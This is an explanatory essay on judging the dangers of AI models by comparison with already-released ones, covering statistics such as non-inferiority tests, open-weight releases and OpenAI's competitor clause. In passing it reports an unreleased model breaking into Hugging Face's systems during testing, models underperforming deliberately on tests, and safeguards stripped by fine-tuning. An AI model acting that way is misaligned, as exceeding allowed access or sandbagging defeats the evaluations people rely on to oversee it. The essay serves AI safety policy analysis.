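Developers compare a new model with a released one partly to save time and staff. They can run automated tests quickly, whereas a laboratory trial with novices takes months, so no developer could run one for every small update. The Frontier Model Forum says that comparison is usually enough to assess models below the frontier, which leaves more time and specialist staff for the models most likely to be dangerous.

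The comparison also uses existing evidence. If experts have spent months studying a large model, it would be wasteful to ignore their work when the developer releases a smaller version with the same safeguards.

Most importantly, a comparison doesn't need an estimate of absolute risk, which nobody can check in biology. If a new model really is no more dangerous than the first, people who accepted the first have no new reason to object to the second, whatever the absolute risk is. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites the same principle in European transport regulation, where a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

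### The argument in full

For one risk domain, the case for accepting a new model has five premises:

1. The risk from the reference model was acceptable.
2. The tests cover the abilities that matter for the harm.
3. Testers tried equally hard to bring out both models' abilities.
4. The new model is no more capable on those tests, apart from a small margin chosen in advance.
5. Both models have similar safeguards and are available to similar people, and the outside world hasn't changed in ways that matter.

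If all five hold, the risk from the new model is acceptable too. The argument in OpenAI's marginal-risk clause is weaker, because the competitor's model is dangerous and poorly guarded. It relies only on the world already facing the risk, not on anyone having found that model acceptable.

### Was the reference model acceptable?

A model's release doesn't prove that its risk was acceptable, and neither does the absence of a disaster since then. Even if a model carried a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, nine years out of ten would pass without one.

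Developers can also misjudge their own models. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. If a developer makes such a mistake about a reference model, the mistake carries over to every model that later passes by comparison with it.

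Improved testing methods create a subtler problem. Suppose a developer accepted a model in 2025 because it scored 45% on a biology test. With better tools in 2026, the same model scores 60%, and so does its successor. The two models are equally capable, but nobody has decided that a model scoring 60% is acceptable. The developer should reconsider the original decision before relying on it to accept the successor. OpenAI recognises part of this problem, since it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

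### Do the tests show the real difference?

Almost any new model would pass a saturated test, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends tests on which models still score differently and whose scores correlate with a broad range of abilities.

An old test can also miss new kinds of ability. A model that can interpret photographs of a failed experiment might help a novice more than its predecessor did, even if it scores lower on written questions. The Forum advises developers to ask experts whether such an ability removes an obstacle to serious harm. Capability tests don't measure how a model tends to behave. For loss-of-control risk, a slightly less capable model could be more dangerous than its predecessor if it ignores instructions more often.

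Unequal testing can hide a difference between models too. A better harness can matter more than a better model, as Booz Allen's experiment with Claude Sonnet suggested. If refusals count as wrong answers, a model can also score below a less capable one that answers everything, even though someone who got around the refusals would have the more capable assistant.

The Forum recommends using the same prompting methods for both models, checking for refusals and deliberate underperformance, and comparing models at similar stages of development. An outside evaluator could check the developer's comparison. But under the EU Code, a developer that shows its model to be similarly safe can avoid outside evaluation, so a flawed comparison may exempt the developer from the evaluation that would reveal the flaw.

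### What changes when anyone can download the model

A model's risk can change when people get a different kind of access to it. OpenAI's framework may require the company to reassess an existing model if it releases the weights or lets users fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples.

In an invented example, a closed model and a weaker open-weight model each receive 1,000 requests for help with an attack, each from a different person. The closed model's safeguards stop 98% of the requests, and 10% of the people who get help succeed. The open-weight model's users have removed its safeguards, so all of them get help, but only 5% succeed because the model is less capable. The closed model therefore contributes to 2 successful attacks and the open-weight model to 50.

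| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who get help | 20 | 1,000 |
| Success rate with help | 10% | 5% |
| Successful attacks | 2 | 50 |

The open-weight model is half as capable but leads to 25 times as many successful attacks. Someone who judged the releases by a capability test would pick the wrong one as more dangerous, even if the test ranked the two models' capabilities correctly.

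The example assumes that every user can remove the safeguards, which is more plausible than it sounds. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. They cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. But running the largest models still takes a lot of computing power, so the danger from those models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

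Fine-tuning can add abilities, so a fair comparison has to consider the most dangerous version someone could make from the weights, not just the version the developer publishes. The developer cannot recall the weights after release if the comparison turns out to be wrong.

A reference model can still be useful for judging an open-weight release if its own weights are public and its risk was acceptable without safeguards. In that case, a new model that remains weaker than the reference after fine-tuning probably adds little risk. A closed model whose risk was acceptable only because of its filters is not a useful reference for an open-weight release.

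This is a weakness in using the best closed models to decide how much testing an open-weight model needs. The closed models have safeguards, and they keep improving. An open-weight model seven months behind in November 2026 would match the best closed models of April, when Claude Mythos Preview first completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, so it could be well below the frontier and still be dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly address this by also setting red lines that don't depend on other models and by recommending lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. METR's phrase "any hazardous AI models" could also help if it means that a model must be well behind the weakest hazardous model, not just the best one.

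### Why "no higher" is weak evidence

Suppose all the other premises hold and both models answer 200 questions, with the reference model scoring 60% and the new model 58%. If an analyst treats the two sets of answers as independent, the 2-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so the new model's true score could be anywhere from about 12 points below the reference model's to about 8 points above it. If the new model were truly 5 points better, it would still score no higher than the reference model about one time in six.

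Testing for a statistically significant difference doesn't solve this problem. A rise from 60% to 69% wouldn't be significant on a test with 200 questions, nor would a rise from 60% to 77.5% on a test with 40. A developer that accepts every model whose score hasn't risen significantly can therefore make acceptance easier by using a smaller test.

A *non-inferiority test* reverses the usual burden of proof. Medical researchers use it to show that a new drug isn't much worse than an existing one. For AI risk, "worse" means more capable of causing harm. The developer chooses the largest increase in risk score it would tolerate, say 5 points, and assumes that the new model exceeds the reference model by at least that much. It rejects this assumption only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the gap is below 5 points.

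In the example, the upper end is about 8 points, so the new model fails even though its score is lower. To pass with 200 questions, it would need to score nearly 5 points below the reference model. For an equally capable model to have an 80% chance of passing, the test would need about 1,500 questions. A small test now makes passing harder, which rightly encourages a developer that wants to release its model to use more questions.

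The method can't determine how large the margin should be. A five-point difference on a quiz might mean very little, or it might reflect the ability that lets a beginner finish a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum advises being stricter near a dangerous level, which suggests a smaller margin there, but someone still has to judge how close that level is.

### Comparing the answers question by question

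Developers can get much more information from the same questions by comparing the models' answers to each one. Here both models score 60% on 200 questions:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | 108 | 12 |
| Reference model wrong | 12 | 68 |

The 176 questions on which both models were right or both were wrong don't contribute to the gap. If $b$ is the number that only the new model answered correctly, $c$ is the number that only the reference model answered correctly, and $n$ is the total, the standard error of the gap is

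$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b=c=12$ and $n=200$, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the 95% margin is 4.8 points and the new model just passes the 5-point test. This margin is half the one calculated by treating the answers as independent. Halving it without pairing the answers would have taken four times as many questions. If an equally capable model disagreed with the reference model this rarely, the test would need about 380 questions to give it an 80% chance of passing, instead of 1,500.

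The gain from pairing the models' results on each question depends on how often the models disagree. Two versions of one developer's model will often fail the same questions, so pairing helps a lot. It may help less with a competitor's model. The developer would also need that model's answers to each question, which published scores don't provide.

Pairing the answers also shows that the new model answered 12 questions the reference model couldn't, which the totals don't show. If those questions concern mistakes that usually stop a beginner, the new model may be more dangerous even though its score is the same. An expert could read the 12 questions in an afternoon, which might be more informative than testing the model on several hundred more.

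### Small increases add up

Suppose a developer releases five successive models, each 3 points more capable than the one before. The developer compares each model only with its predecessor and allows an increase of up to 5 points.

| Model | Score | Increase over previous model | Increase over original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | | |
| First successor | 63% | 3 | 3 |
| Second successor | 66% | 3 | 6 |
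| Third successor | 69% | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth successor | 72% | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth successor | 75% | 3 | 15 |

All five models pass, but the total increase is 15 points, three times the margin. Better statistics wouldn't prevent this, because each increase really is below 5 points. If the developer compared every model with the original, the second successor would already fail.

A 15-point rise can also greatly understate the increase in harm, because gains at each step of an attack multiply.

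Tse and colleagues warn that risk can compound in this way across releases, and recommend that developers periodically check whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold. The same thing can happen across an industry if each company compares its model with a competitor's latest. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, and note that the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) also warns of "risk creep".

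A fixed baseline is the simplest remedy. OpenAI uses one in its High threshold for biology, which measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. That baseline doesn't move when OpenAI or a competitor releases a better model. By contrast, when OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model below the High level, its framework ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for the new version unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Capability could drift upwards over a series of such models if OpenAI checked each one for a significant rise only against the one before it.

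As models improve, nearly every new one will eventually exceed a fixed baseline. The developer then has to assess the danger directly, because it can no longer show that the new model is like the one it originally accepted. A developer that finds this too strict could instead allow a total increase of 5 points since its last full assessment, however many models it releases in between.

### A separate comparison for each domain

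A lower risk score in one domain doesn't make up for a higher one in another. Suppose the reference model scores 60% on a cyber test and 40% on a biology test, and a new model scores 48% on both. The average falls from 50% to 48%, so the new model looks slightly safer. But it would be more help to someone who wants to grow a dangerous virus, and being worse at hacking doesn't reduce that risk.

To claim that the first change outweighs the second, the developer needs an exchange rate between cyber and biology points, and the expected-harm estimates don't provide one. The developer doesn't need an exchange rate if the new model is no more capable than the released one in any domain. OpenAI's clause also compares models within each domain, since a competitor's cyber model could justify weaker safeguards only for cyber.

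Separate comparisons for each domain are harder to pass. If a safe model had an 80% chance of passing in each of five domains, and the results were independent, it would pass all five only about a third of the time. To pass all five 80% of the time, it would need about a 96% chance in each, which requires larger tests. But a failed comparison can lead to a fuller assessment in that domain instead of blocking the release. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may prefer to assess too many models this way, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

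### When the reference model belongs to a competitor

The idea behind OpenAI's marginal-risk clause is reasonable. If anyone can get the same dangerous help from another company's model, a strict filter on OpenAI's model prevents less harm, but it may still inconvenience legitimate users and put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI found that, in 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks considered competitors' models in some way. Anthropic said in its policy at the time that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

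Williams and colleagues argue that a second poorly guarded model adds misuse risk unless attackers know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. These conditions often won't hold. An attacker might use a famous model without knowing that a more obscure one is less protected, or use one model to plan an attack and another to write the code.

Other harms grow with the number of models or users. If one chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, weakening the safeguards on a second exposes more people to such advice. If each of two models had an independent 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 2%.

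OpenAI would also have to judge a competitor's abilities and safeguards from the outside. If it overestimated the abilities or underestimated the safeguards, it could weaken its own safeguards without good reason. Competitive pressure makes both errors more tempting.

The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor sets only a low minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests and a competitor's stop 20%. OpenAI could reduce its figure to 30% and still be more protective, but 14 times as many harmful requests would get through. The requirement not to increase overall risk meaningfully would have to prevent this, and whether it does depends on how OpenAI interprets "meaningfully". If other developers followed the same rule, the least careful company could lower standards across the industry.

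Critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025). Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index of AI companies' safety practices also objected that clauses tied to competitors weaken commitments. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

OpenAI's promise to announce any change would at least let outsiders challenge its reasoning. The clause would be harder to misuse if an independent body had to confirm the competitor's abilities and safeguards first, and if OpenAI had to say in advance how large an increase in risk it would consider meaningful.
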